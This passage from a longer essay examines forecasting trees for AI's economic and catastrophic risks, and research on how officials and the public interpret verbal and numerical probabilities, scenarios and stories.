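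The method's biggest practical drawback was the work needed to interview 24 people, write 75 questions and persuade busy experts to forecast them. Experts enjoyed proposing questions much more than judging them. McCaslin and colleagues suggested giving some of the work to language models, and there was already a hint that this could succeed. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a post about work done with Rajashree Agrawal, describes a contest at a 2023 forecasting conference. Half the participants wrote questions that would help predict a distant outcome, such as the share of marriages in 2050 that will be between people of the same sex. The other half scored these questions alongside others from a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task, without knowing which came from the model. The model's questions scored higher on average. The contest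 was tiny, but the model was also very weak by today's standards.

AI models can now also help estimate the probabilities in a tree. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, notes that AI has been beating people at forecasting geopolitical events. Filling in a tree is therefore quickly becoming easier, though the models' answers to conditional questions are not necessarily good.

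### A trend with a departure inside it

The Institute's next major use of a forecasting tree was simpler, with a single split into three outcomes. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI professionals from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey.

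Respondents read three descriptions of what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it beats people at most mental and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and can run a robot in any home or factory. Respondents had to judge for themselves how fast businesses would adopt AI.

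Economists gave the slow scenario a 39% probability, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Everyone then forecast American economic growth four times, once averaging over all their uncertainty and once under each of the three scenarios. The table gives each group's median forecast of average annual growth, both unconditionally and in the rapid scenario.

| Group | 2025–29, unconditional | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, unconditional | 2045–49, rapid AI |
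|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI professionals | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' unconditional forecast of 2.5% annual growth is near the recent trend, though government and private forecasters typically expect about 2%. A treasury official who saw only the economists' figure could reasonably conclude that AI needed no special plan. But on the rapid branch, growth of 3.5% would make the economy of 2050 a quarter larger than growth of 2.5% would, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. On that branch, economists also expect the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth by then, a share last seen in 1939. The share of adults working or looking for work would fall from about 62% to 55%, with AI accounting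 for roughly half of the fall, or ten million jobs.

The overall forecast barely reflects the rapid-AI branch because that branch is unlikely. If growth is 3.3% in the 14% of futures with rapid AI and 2.5% overall, it must be about 2.4% in the rest. The possibility of rapid AI therefore adds only about a tenth of a point to the overall forecast. This calculation is approximate because the figures are medians.

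The branches also make the forecast easier to update. The survey closed in February 2026, before much of that year's progress in mathematics and coding. An official who now thinks the rapid scenario has a 40% chance can keep the economists' other answers and calculate a new overall forecast, 0.4 × 3.3 + 0.6 × 2.4, or about 2.8%. With only the old overall forecast of 2.5%, the official would have to ask the economists again.

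Even that large change in the odds moves growth by only a few tenths of a point, because most economists doubt that very capable AI would transform the economy quickly. They cite slow adoption, shortages of power and chips, and the lack of any precedent for double-digit growth in a rich country. But the median economist's 80% range for growth late in the 2040s, if AI advances rapidly, is wide, from 1% to 7%. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite. If Karger and colleagues are right, another record on a test of AI ability will do little to settle the argument, and evidence about adoption and output would be more useful to officials.

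That finding depends on who answered. Of the nearly 4,900 experts invited, 147 finished the survey. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited. The team reweighted their answers for experience and region, but could not correct for whatever made people willing to spend eight hours on an AI survey.

### Paths double with every fork

The economists' survey was manageable because it had only one fork. Each additional yes-or-no fork doubles the number of paths, so n forks give 2ⁿ. When the Institute combined the superforecasters' four best questions into a tree, seven people estimated the probabilities for its 16 possible futures. Their average estimate of extinction risk fell to 0.3 times its starting level if none of the four alarming events happened, and rose to 10.7 times that level if all four did.

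Ten forks would give 1,024 paths. A forecaster would need 1,023 probabilities for the forks and another 1,024 for the final outcome, which would take 34 hours at a minute each. An AI system could produce them in moments, but nobody could check most of them. History follows one path, and a forecast on any other path never gets a score. The superforecasters gave a 2.8% chance to the future in which extinction-level pathogens become practical and AI also causes mass deaths, so their risk estimate for that branch will very probably remain untested. (A forecast of extinction has the further problem that nobody could mark it correct.)

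Asking about each event separately and multiplying the results can greatly overstate the risk. When superforecasters considered four events separately, the events raised the risk of extinction by average factors of 13.4, 23.2, 1.9 and 2.4. The product is about 1,400, which would turn a 0.25% risk into one of more than 100%. The factor from the actual tree was 10.7. Some of the gap comes from extreme individual answers and from averaging them differently. But the four events also overlap, so someone who has already taken into account AI killing a million people learns less from hearing that it sought power.

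One remedy is to prune the tree. The Institute cut its 75 questions by their expected value of information, and an official may need only the two or three forks that a pending decision depends on. Another is to leave out weak links. A Bayesian network requires probabilities for an event only under each combination of outcomes of the events it directly depends on. If each of ten events depends directly on at most two earlier ones, the network needs at most 1 + 2 + (8 × 4) = 35 probabilities, compared with 1,023 for a tree that allows every possible link. The author then has to defend the missing links, much as CFG had to defend the combinations of factors it threw out, but critics can dispute those choices more easily than a thousand hurried guesses.

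### When a good policy looks dangerous

A tree with only a few well-chosen forks can still mislead a minister who uses it to pick a policy. It can make an ineffective policy look helpful, as it did with the slowdown in the first section, or make a helpful policy look harmful.

Suppose an alarming AI incident has a 30% chance of happening. Governments have a 60% chance of pausing AI development after an incident and a 10% chance otherwise. Without a pause, the risk of catastrophe is 40% after an incident and 4% otherwise, and a pause halves the risk in both cases. There are four possible futures, depending on whether an incident happens and whether governments pause.

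| Future | Chance | Risk of catastrophe | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident, then a pause | 18% | 20% | 3.6% |
| Incident, no pause | 12% | 40% | 4.8% |
| No incident, pause | 7% | 2% | 0.14% |
| No incident, no pause | 63% | 4% | 2.52% |

Forecasters who know all these numbers should give the following answers when someone asks about the risk with and without a pause.

P(catastrophe | pause) = (3.6 + 0.14) / (18 + 7) ≈ 15%

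P(catastrophe | no pause) = (4.8 + 2.52) / (12 + 63) ≈ 10%

Both answers are correct, but a minister who treated them as the effect of pausing would reject a policy that halves the risk whatever happens. Governments mostly pause when things already look bad, and an incident has occurred in 72% of the futures with a pause but only 16% of those without one. Similarly, hospital patients are more likely to die than people at home largely because they were already sicker.

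To find the effect of the pause, the minister has to keep the chance of an incident at 30% in both calculations.

Risk if governments always pause = 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2% = 7.4%

Risk if governments never pause = 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 4% = 14.8%

This works because the tree has a fork for the incident before the fork for the pause. A tree with the pause alone would show only the 15% and the 10%. The tree therefore has to include everything that both prompts the policy and affects the outcome, some of which outsiders may not be able to see. If a government pauses because secret intelligence reveals a danger, forecasters who leave out that intelligence will wrongly attribute the danger to the pause.

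Forecasters can also answer again closer to the decision. After an incident, they would put the risk at 20% with a pause and 40% without one. This removes the confusion as long as the forecasters know what the government knows.

A more direct remedy is to ask forecasters for the policy's effect. Karger and colleagues asked respondents what each of six policies would do if the government adopted it in isolation. In the rapid scenario, economists expected a retraining programme to raise the share of adults in the labour force by one percentage point by 2030, about 2.8 million people, and a universal basic income to lower it by two points. The economists gave the retraining programme only a 10% chance of becoming law. If the researchers had instead asked how many people would be working in the futures where Congress passes the programme, the answer might have been lower than the baseline, because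 Congress would be acting in response to mass layoffs.

The wording of the question matters because a forecaster asked what happens "if governments pause" may also imagine why they paused. It would be better to ask about a pause that begins on a set date, whatever happens that year. The same distinction matters when reading Lifland's table of plans. If the 72% for Plan A describes futures in which Washington and Beijing choose to cooperate, some of its lead over Plan D may come from how sensible those governments already were.

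Answering causal questions well is a separate skill, which researchers have begun to test. Vivalt gave language models the plans of economic studies from 39 papers and asked them to predict the 3,068 effects the studies measured. The models did substantially better than assuming no effect or using the average effect from other papers. Such forecasts could become a useful first estimate for a policy like retraining, which governments can try on some people and not on others. Nobody has run a trial of a worldwide pause in AI development, so a minister who hears that a pause would halve the risk should ask for the reasoning behind the number.

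## How officials read probabilities and intelligence estimates

Officials need to understand a probability before they can ask for the reasoning behind it, and critics of numerical estimates doubt that they will understand it. Some critics expect officials to trust a figure such as 65% more than the evidence justifies and to rush into action. Others think that analysts reason in words and judge badly when they have to write percentages. Friedman and colleagues tested both concerns in their 2017 experiments on people who work with such estimates professionally.

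### Numbers in a hostage rescue

The 407 officials were students at two American military colleges. Sixty-two percent were lieutenant colonels, colonels or their naval equivalents. A quarter were civilians from the intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies, and the rest were foreign officers. Another 3,017 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where members of the public do small online jobs for pay.

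In the main test, 208 officials and 1,458 online participants read hypothetical proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a programme of aid to local forces fighting insurgents. Participants were randomly assigned to see the odds either as percentages or as phrases from the seven-step scale used in American intelligence estimates. They then rated their support for the action and for waiting for more information, each from one to seven.

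Each proposal had a pessimistic, a neutral and an optimistic version. In the neutral version of the rescue proposal, analysts think it "likely", or 65% likely, that three American aid workers are in a particular compound in Syria. If they are there, special forces are "very likely", or 80% likely, to bring them out alive. There is an even chance that American soldiers will be wounded or killed, and the captors will almost certainly kill the hostages if the raid fails. The chance that the aid workers are in the compound is 50% in the pessimistic version and 80% in the optimistic one. The other 199 officials, at the second college, read only the neutral version of the rescue proposal.

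The table shows how much support changed when percentages replaced phrases. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a change at least that large.

| Participants | Proposals | Change in support (seven-point scale) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 208 officials | All | −0.10 | 0.49 |
| 208 officials | Neutral rescue | −0.92 | 0.03 |
| 199 officials | Neutral rescue | −0.81 | below 0.001 |
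| Online participants | All | −0.45 | below 0.001 |
| Online participants | Neutral rescue | −0.98 | below 0.001 |

Numbers did not reliably raise support for any proposal in any version, so the results did not support the fear that they would cause a rush to action. Numbers also made the 199 officials who read only the rescue scenario more willing to wait, scoring 4.11 on the scale instead of 3.14.

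Friedman and colleagues conclude that numbers make decision makers more cautious, but for officials the evidence comes almost entirely from the neutral version of the rescue proposal. Among the 208 officials, this was the only one of nine combinations of proposal and version to show a clear effect. With nine comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about a quarter of the time. The rescue result is still solid, because the second college and the online participants showed the same drop. It is much less certain that officials would react the same way to other decisions.

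The experiments don't explain the drop, and Friedman and colleagues leave open whether officials were weighing the risks more carefully or just disliked acting on numbers. Some officials may have multiplied the percentages. The chance that the hostages are in the compound and come out alive is 0.65 × 0.80, or 52%, which is close to even, while "likely" followed by "very likely" sounds more promising. A reader told that success is "likely" may also take the word as encouragement to act, as well as an estimate of the odds.

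The experiment also provides evidence on whether officials round every probability to yes or no. Participants generally opposed proposals with pessimistic odds and supported those with optimistic ones. The three versions of the hostage rescue gave a 50%, 65% or 80% chance of finding the hostages. People who treated every probability above 50% as a "yes" would have rated the 65% and 80% versions alike, and people who ignored the odds would have rated all three alike.

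### When officials make the estimate

In the other experiment, officials judged the odds themselves. They answered 35 questions. Of these, 30 were factual, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, and five were forecasts, such as whether Syria's president would be dead or out of the country within six months. Half the participants could answer with any percentage, and half had to choose from the seven phrases. To score both groups fairly, the researchers sorted the percentages into the ranges that the phrases covered and gave every answer in a range the same value.

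The officials who wrote percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who chose phrases. Their answers were also more extreme, on average 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for the phrases. An analyst who is nearly sure may write 95%. If she had to choose a phrase, she might pick "very likely", which covers 80% to 95% in the current American guidelines, so the coarser scale hides some of her overconfidence.

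The penalty fell to 6% when the researchers scored the phrases by the meanings people usually give them. It also came mainly from the weakest judges. Without the worst quarter of officials, it fell from the original 14% to 5%, and in the better half there was no significant difference. This fits the tournament evidence that rounding harms the forecasts of careful people.

Friedman later repeated the comparison on a much larger group of 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO members and partner countries, and found no meaningful difference between words and numbers. Both groups were badly overconfident. Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. The errors were larger at the top of the scale, so officials were especially prone to believing false statements. Two minutes of training significantly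 reduced the overconfidence.

These were quick answers to survey questions, and a government would put more effort into a real decision. Friedman argues that the answers are still relevant because first impressions shape later analysis and leaders often act on intuition, as the Bush administration did when it assumed American forces could easily stabilise Iraq.

The tendency to believe false statements may lead a minister to give too high a probability when asked about a single vivid possibility, such as human-level AI by 2030. Friedman advises intelligence agencies to make analysts consider several hypotheses at once. For an AI timeline, that would mean asking for a probability for each coming presidential term instead of for one date.

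### What readers take the words to mean

Officials cannot weigh an adviser's estimate properly if they understand its words differently from the adviser, as Kent found his own colleagues did. Psychologists have since measured such differences. The IPCC's reports are a good test because the IPCC publishes a table of what its probability words mean. In its 2007 report, "very likely" meant a chance above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%.

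In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC report and estimate the probability its writers had in mind. One group saw only the sentences, another could click a button at any time to open the IPCC's table defining its probability phrases, and the rest saw a numerical range next to each phrase.

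When the sentences contained no numbers, a quarter of the volunteers thought "very likely" meant less than 70%. The median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, the same as for "unlikely". Access to the table helped only slightly. Printing the range beside the phrase cut the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's meaning from 53% to 41%.

Professionals make similar mistakes. In *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) tested 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets, who were reading English as a foreign language. The table compares the median readings from the two studies with the official meanings.

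| Phrase | Official meaning | Median reading | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% (IPCC) | 86% | Illinois volunteers |
| Very unlikely | below 10% (IPCC) | 33% | Illinois volunteers |
| Likely | about 65% (UK intelligence) | 70% | Dutch analysts and cadets |
| Realistic possibility | about 45% (UK intelligence) | 60% | Dutch analysts and cadets |
| Remote chance | 1% to 5% (UK intelligence) | 30% | Dutch analysts and cadets |

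The Dutch readers put "highly unlikely" at 10% and took "remote chance", the lowest phrase on the British scale, to be three times as likely. Individual readings of "remote chance" ranged from 5% to 65%. If an adviser describes a catastrophic AI accident as a remote chance, one minister could therefore think it has a one in twenty chance of happening, and another could think it more likely than not.

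Analysts aren't consistent when they write, either. *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, 2018) describes a study in which 119 CIA analysts together listed 170 phrases they used for different odds. Dhami and colleagues also mention an early study in which recipients of intelligence assessments took the phrases to mean lower odds than the analysts who wrote them did.

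*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (2021) is the most direct comparison of the two formats. Mandel and Irwin showed 1,202 American and Canadian adults the NATO scale, on which "likely" means 60% to 90% and "unlikely" means 10% to 40%. Participants then read a forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive, expressed as a phrase, a phrase with its range, or the range alone. They gave their best estimate of the probability the analyst had in mind.

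When people saw only the phrase, 40% of their best estimates fell inside the correct range. When they saw the numerical range, with or without the phrase, 69% did. Many people who saw only a phrase seem to have given up on turning it into a number. About 37% of them gave an answer between 49% and 51%, compared with 9% of those who saw both and 6% of those who saw only the range. As a result, the median readings of "likely" and "unlikely" were almost the same.

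This is good evidence for including numbers, which reduce misreading but don't eliminate it. Only 69% of people gave a best estimate within the range, even though it stayed on the screen while they answered.

Adding numbers to probability phrases has helped readers across countries and scales. Budescu's team repeated the IPCC experiment in 24 countries and 17 languages, and Fordham University reports that adding numbers doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme phrases. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested four ways of showing the American intelligence scale to 924 people and found that numerical ranges in the text improved agreement.

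Researchers still disagree about whether to keep probability words such as "likely". Budescu (2016) proposed that the IPCC keep them because some readers prefer words, but let authors print a narrower range when the evidence allows, such as "likely (65%–75%)". *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* raises the option of printing only the range, which could then show the analyst's own uncertainty instead of a category's official limits. In Mandel and Irwin's experiment, including the words gave no benefit over numbers alone.

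Dhami and colleagues tested pictures as a way to convey probability without words or numbers. Participants saw charts linking suspects to an insurgent group, with darker or thicker lines for more probable links. Most guessed correctly that darker or thicker meant more likely, but they disagreed about as much when interpreting the pictures as when interpreting words. When asked about the same link again, they gave the same answer 84% of the time with words, 63% with darkness and 54% with thickness. The study didn't test numbers, so it can't show how pictures compare with percentages, but it suggests that a forecast drawn as a fading bar across the 2030s would be a poor substitute for dates and probabilities.

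Intelligence agencies know about this research but still mostly express probabilities in words. Fischhoff (2011), in *Communicating About Analysis*, notes that people prefer to receive numbers but to give words, which are easier to produce. Canadian analysts also favored words because they worried that managers would grade them using numbers, which are easy to check.

### Acting on the gist

A reader could interpret a percentage correctly and still not use it. According to Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd's fuzzy-trace theory in psychology, people store new information in two forms. The verbatim form keeps the exact figures and wording, while the gist is the information's basic meaning to them. People prefer to base decisions on the gist, and experts do so more than novices.

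The standard example concerns a disease that threatens 600 people. Offered a choice between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, most people take the certain option. When the same options are described as 400 people dying for certain and a one-in-three chance that nobody dies, most people gamble. On Reyna and Brainerd's account, people reduce the first description to a choice between "some people are saved" and "perhaps nobody is saved", and the second to a choice between "some people die" and "perhaps nobody dies".

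Experimenters have tested this explanation by removing parts of the problem's wording. When they leave out the two-in-three chance that nobody is saved, the effect weakens, although the odds haven't changed. When they keep that part and leave out the one-in-three chance that everyone is saved, the effect comes back. People who were multiplying probabilities by lives would not respond this way. When Reyna's group gave similar problems to American intelligence agents, the wording swayed them more than it swayed college students.

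The intelligence on Iraq's aluminium tubes is a real case of the same pattern. In 2002 the CIA judged that the tubes were probably for enriching uranium. Engineers at the Department of Energy thought this use was credible but unlikely, and that rockets were a better explanation. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency found the CIA's presentation very compelling. A fuzzy-trace theorist would say that the CIA's simple claim was easier to remember than a comparison of two possibilities. But the Energy Department's objections also had a limited circulation, so some readers may have accepted the CIA's claim because they never saw the objections.

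The theory predicts that a minister shown an AI timeline will forget most of the figures and remember a one-sentence summary. One minister might summarise Toby Ord's broad distribution for transformative AI as "nobody knows", and another as "it could happen while I'm in office". Both summaries are accurate, but the second is much more likely to lead to a plan. The mayor in Ord's volcano example read the number correctly but drew the wrong gist from it.

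In practice, the theory suggests giving the gist along with the figure. An adviser might write that transformative AI could arrive before 2031 (about a 20% chance, on Ord's numbers), and that this is likely enough to need a plan. The minister can then check the wording against the number and see why the number matters.

That advice has a drawback, because "too likely to leave without a plan" is a judgement about policy, which intelligence analysts try hard to leave to the people they advise. The theory's solution is to take the gist from experts and, when they disagree, to look for a broader statement that covers their views. For AI timelines, that statement might be that arrival within five years and arrival after 2050 are both realistic. This is fair to the experts, but it's close to "nobody knows", so the adviser would still have to explain what a government should do about it.

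### Two presidents

Before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011, Barack Obama's advisers put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound in Abbottabad at anywhere from roughly 30% to 95%. The journalist Mark Bowden, who reconstructed the meetings, describes Obama ending the argument by calling the odds fifty-fifty. In the week after the raid, Obama told CBS's *60 Minutes* that it "was still a 55/45 situation", and that there would have been problems if the compound had turned out to belong to a wealthy prince from Dubai.

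Fifty-fifty was a poor summary of the advisers' estimates, which ranged from 30% to 95%. The midpoint is about 62%, and if the advisers were judging the same evidence, a figure near the middle of their estimates would have been a better guess. Like many of Mandel and Irwin's participants, Obama may have used "fifty-fifty" to mean that nobody could be sure. But the error would have mattered only if his threshold for ordering the raid lay between 50% and the better estimate. He evidently thought a 50% chance was enough, given the value of a successful raid.

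George W. Bush received scenarios for Iraq in a classified estimate that the intelligence agencies completed in July 2004, covering the country's prospects up to the end of 2005. *The New York Times* reported in September that the estimate described three possible paths, of which the worst led towards civil war and the best to a tenuous stability. On 21 September, Bush told reporters that the CIA had said life could be lousy, okay or better, and that "they were just guessing as to what the conditions might be like". Two days later he said he should have used the word "estimate".

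Bush's summary was wrong on an important point, because "better" is too favorable a description of tenuous stability. It also reduced the three paths to a statement that is true of any country at any time. Contrasting scenarios can be reduced this way because they are meant to cover a wide range. An official who wanted to dismiss CFG's ten endings could accurately summarize them as "AI might go well or badly."

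The two cases can't show that numbers work better than scenarios, because too much else was different. Obama was making a decision in private after months of briefings, while Bush was defending a war in public six weeks before an election, with Iraq's prime minister beside him. Bush may have understood the estimate well. A published 50% probability for the path towards civil war would have been harder to dismiss as guessing, though under that much pressure he could still have tried.

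### From a hostage rescue to an AI timeline

The research on probability phrases applies most directly to AI. Students, analysts and the public all misread these phrases, in many languages, and there is no reason to think that "likely" becomes clearer when the subject is AI. The findings on how officials act when given numerical probabilities are harder to apply to AI, and Friedman and colleagues say that their results don't directly apply outside national security.

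In the hostage experiment, the cautious choice was to wait and learn more. Waiting is less clearly the safe option with AI, if Ord is right that clarity will come too late. We can't tell from the experiment how a government weighing a costly slowdown would respond to a 50% forecast. It might become less confident and put off the decision, as officials did when given numbers in the experiment, or it might see rapid AI development as the risky action and become more willing to restrain it.

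The percentages in the rescue were also easier to use than an AI timeline. Each referred to one definite event, such as the hostages being in the compound, and came with a specific proposal to accept or reject. A timeline spreads its probability over decades, often for a milestone that experts define differently, and usually comes without a proposal. It may also include chances as small as 1%, whereas the neutral rescue had none below 35%. The officials reacted sensibly to 50%, 65% and 80%, but that is little evidence of how they would treat a small chance of disaster in the next few years.

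Fischhoff recommends that advisers find out what decision a client faces and lead with the facts that could change it. An adviser can apply this to AI timelines by drawing different probabilities from the same distribution. An education minister would need the probability that AI will be able to do most office work before today's pupils leave school, while a diplomat planning an inspection treaty would need the probability that such AI arrives before the inspectors are ready.

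## How stories and branches change what readers think likely

A story about AI usually comes without a probability, so readers estimate one themselves. In principle, every added detail should lower their estimate, because the story comes true only if all its details do. But in experiments since the 1970s, well-chosen details have often raised people's estimates.

### Why an invasion made a diplomatic break seem likelier

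In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran an experiment at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many used scenarios at work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would completely suspend relations, also in 1983.

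A break that comes with an invasion is still a break, so the longer description can't be more probable than the shorter one. Yet the forecasters gave the break alone an average of 0.14% and the invasion with the break 0.47%, using geometric means, which keep a few high answers from dominating. Tversky and Kahneman call the mistake of rating a combination of events as more probable than one of those events alone the conjunction fallacy. The forecasters also gave 0.22% to a 30% fall in oil consumption and 0.36% to the same fall with a dramatic rise in oil prices. A sample of 245 Canadian students gave 2.2% to a flood that drowned over a thousand people somewhere in North America and 3.1% to a flood like that caused by a Californian earthquake.

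Each person saw only one description, so nobody contradicted themselves, and we can't tell from the experiment which group was further from the truth. The people who read about Poland may have guessed too high, but the others may have guessed too low because they had no particular crisis in mind and overlooked a real danger. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way to estimate a probability. A minister who reads one storyline is in the same position as these forecasters, because she isn't also given the outcome on its own to compare it with.

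People make this mistake most often when one detail seems to cause another. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about Mr F., a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question instead combined Mr F.'s heart attack with the age of a different man, Mr G., 29% made the mistake. In a storyline like *AI 2027*, nearly every event helps to cause the next.

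They also warn that stories favour outcomes reached by a chain of likely steps over equally probable outcomes that could happen in many ways, each unlikely. Rapid AI progress has one obvious plot, in which each model helps to build the next. A long delay could come from a war, a financial crash, a treaty, a shortage of power equipment or something nobody has thought of, and none of these makes a convincing story by itself.

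To check whether people just take "probable" to mean "a good story", the researchers had students bet on rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One sequence of rolls was the same as another but with an extra green at the start, so it could never be the better bet. Among the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer one anyway. The error is fairly easy to correct, though. When the researchers showed another 88 students an argument for each sequence, 76% picked the right one.

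### Imagining an outcome

Readers can be swayed without a chain of causes. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record.

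Some students also had to explain the imagined outcome, and this made no further difference. Carroll concluded that imagining an event makes it easier to bring to mind, and that people treat this ease as a sign that the event is likely.

Other psychologists found the same effect for events in people's own lives, such as committing a crime, winning a prize or catching a disease. One also found that the more often people imagined an action, such as giving blood, the more confident they became that they would do it. *Get Real* (Szpunar and Schacter, 2013) tested the effect of repetition on 30 students, who were each asked to imagine 90 pleasant, unpleasant or neutral encounters with people they knew. They imagined half the encounters once, on the final day, and the other half four times, then rated how plausible each one was from 1 to 5.

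| Kind of encounter | Plausibility after imagining it once | Plausibility after imagining it four times |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Unpleasant | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |

The change for neutral encounters could easily be due to chance. Plausibility ratings rose most for unpleasant encounters, from well below those for neutral ones to about the same level. The students whose ratings rose most also tended to report the biggest increases in emotional arousal. The effect may well be similar for an official who hears the same AI disaster described at every briefing. But the sample was small, and a tense meeting with a friend is an ordinary event that people can picture accurately, unlike an AI takeover.

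In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), the psychologist Derek Koehler reviewed the existing experiments and proposed a broader cause than how easily people can imagine an outcome. He argued that when people imagine or explain an outcome, they temporarily assume it is true and see how well it fits what they know. Meanwhile, they interpret evidence in its favour and stop looking for alternatives. On his account, any task that makes people treat a possibility as true will raise their confidence in it.

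Writing a scenario should also make it seem more likely to the people writing it. Authors who spend a year assuming that a story is true are more exposed to this effect than readers who finish it in an afternoon. The AI Futures Project tests policy ideas by having supporters write a plausible story in which the policy works. This should also make those supporters more confident in the policy. To balance this, a sceptic could write a story in which the policy fails.

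### AI dates and AI stories

If imagining an outcome makes it seem likelier, a published date for transformative AI might pull people's expectations towards it. Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tested a similar idea in a March 2024 survey of 2,440 American adults, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*. A control group read no forecast. The others read that transformative AI would cause job losses by either 2026, 2030 or 2060.

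UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the forecasts, taken together, made people more concerned about unemployment caused by technology, but none increased support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. A nearer date generally didn't cause more concern than a distant one. If anything, 2060 worried people slightly more than 2026 did. The forecasts also hardly changed people's views on when the losses would happen, as UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports.

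The result is good evidence against the simple fear that a shocking date will shift the public's expectations toward it. One possible explanation is that many people in early 2024 didn't believe the 2026 date but found 2060 reasonable. Repeating the survey might give a different result now that AI writes much of the software at leading companies.

People who work on AI were no easier to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), participants with a master's-level understanding of machine learning, or at least a year in a relevant job, rated their agreement with statements about AI risk before and after reading a short text. None of the texts shifted their beliefs significantly. A short argument is a much weaker treatment than a long story, and experts have usually heard the argument before.

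In the largest experiment, over 10,000 people read stories about different kinds of harm from AI, according to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*. Stories about future catastrophe raised concern, but people remained more worried about present problems such as bias, disinformation and lost jobs. The catastrophe stories didn't seem to distract them from those problems. These findings are about worry, and people can become more worried about a catastrophe without thinking it more likely.

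A stronger treatment puts readers inside the story. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write about their own lives under some policy. It asks about a person's circumstances, drafts the opening of a scenario set in that person's life, and offers short continuations as the person writes. They tested it on 1,007 people with a story about cuts to American science funding, in which a specialist appointment is 14 months away, and on 894 people with a story about a cyberattack on satellites. Some participants instead read an expert-written story on the same subject, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

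The table shows how much more the personal stories moved people than each alternative did. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

| Subject | Compared with | Closeness of the risk | Support for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite attack | Expert-written story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
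| Satellite attack | Unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

Personal stories reliably made the risk feel closer, but whether they changed people's policy views depended on the topic. In the science study, nearly all the change in policy views came from people who knew little about science funding, and the effect was close to zero among those who knew more. On this evidence, a minister new to AI would be easier to persuade than her technical adviser. But Ashkinaze and colleagues didn't test AI risk, and their index of closeness is not an estimate of probability.

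The claim that a vivid AI story makes AI seem likelier or nearer still rests mostly on studies of elections, football and floods. In the AI experiments, only Menon and Zhang clearly asked about timing, and the answers barely changed.

### Splitting a possibility into parts

Tversky and Koehler offered a general explanation for effects of this kind in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description brings some evidence to mind, which the theory calls its support. The judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the two descriptions' combined support.

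P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

People usually judge an event more likely when it is described in more detail. The detail reminds them of possibilities they had overlooked and makes the ones they had thought of more prominent. For example, people rate death from "heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" as more likely than death from "a natural cause", although the two phrases cover the same deaths. Psychologists call this unpacking.

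Suppose an official is judging whether an AI milestone will arrive by 2035. The support scores in the table are invented.

| How the adviser describes the question | Support for "by 2035" | Support for "later or never" | Judged chance by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side split | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| "By 2035" split into three routes to the milestone | 42 | 70 | 38% |
| "Later or never" split into five causes of delay | 30 | 110 | 21% |

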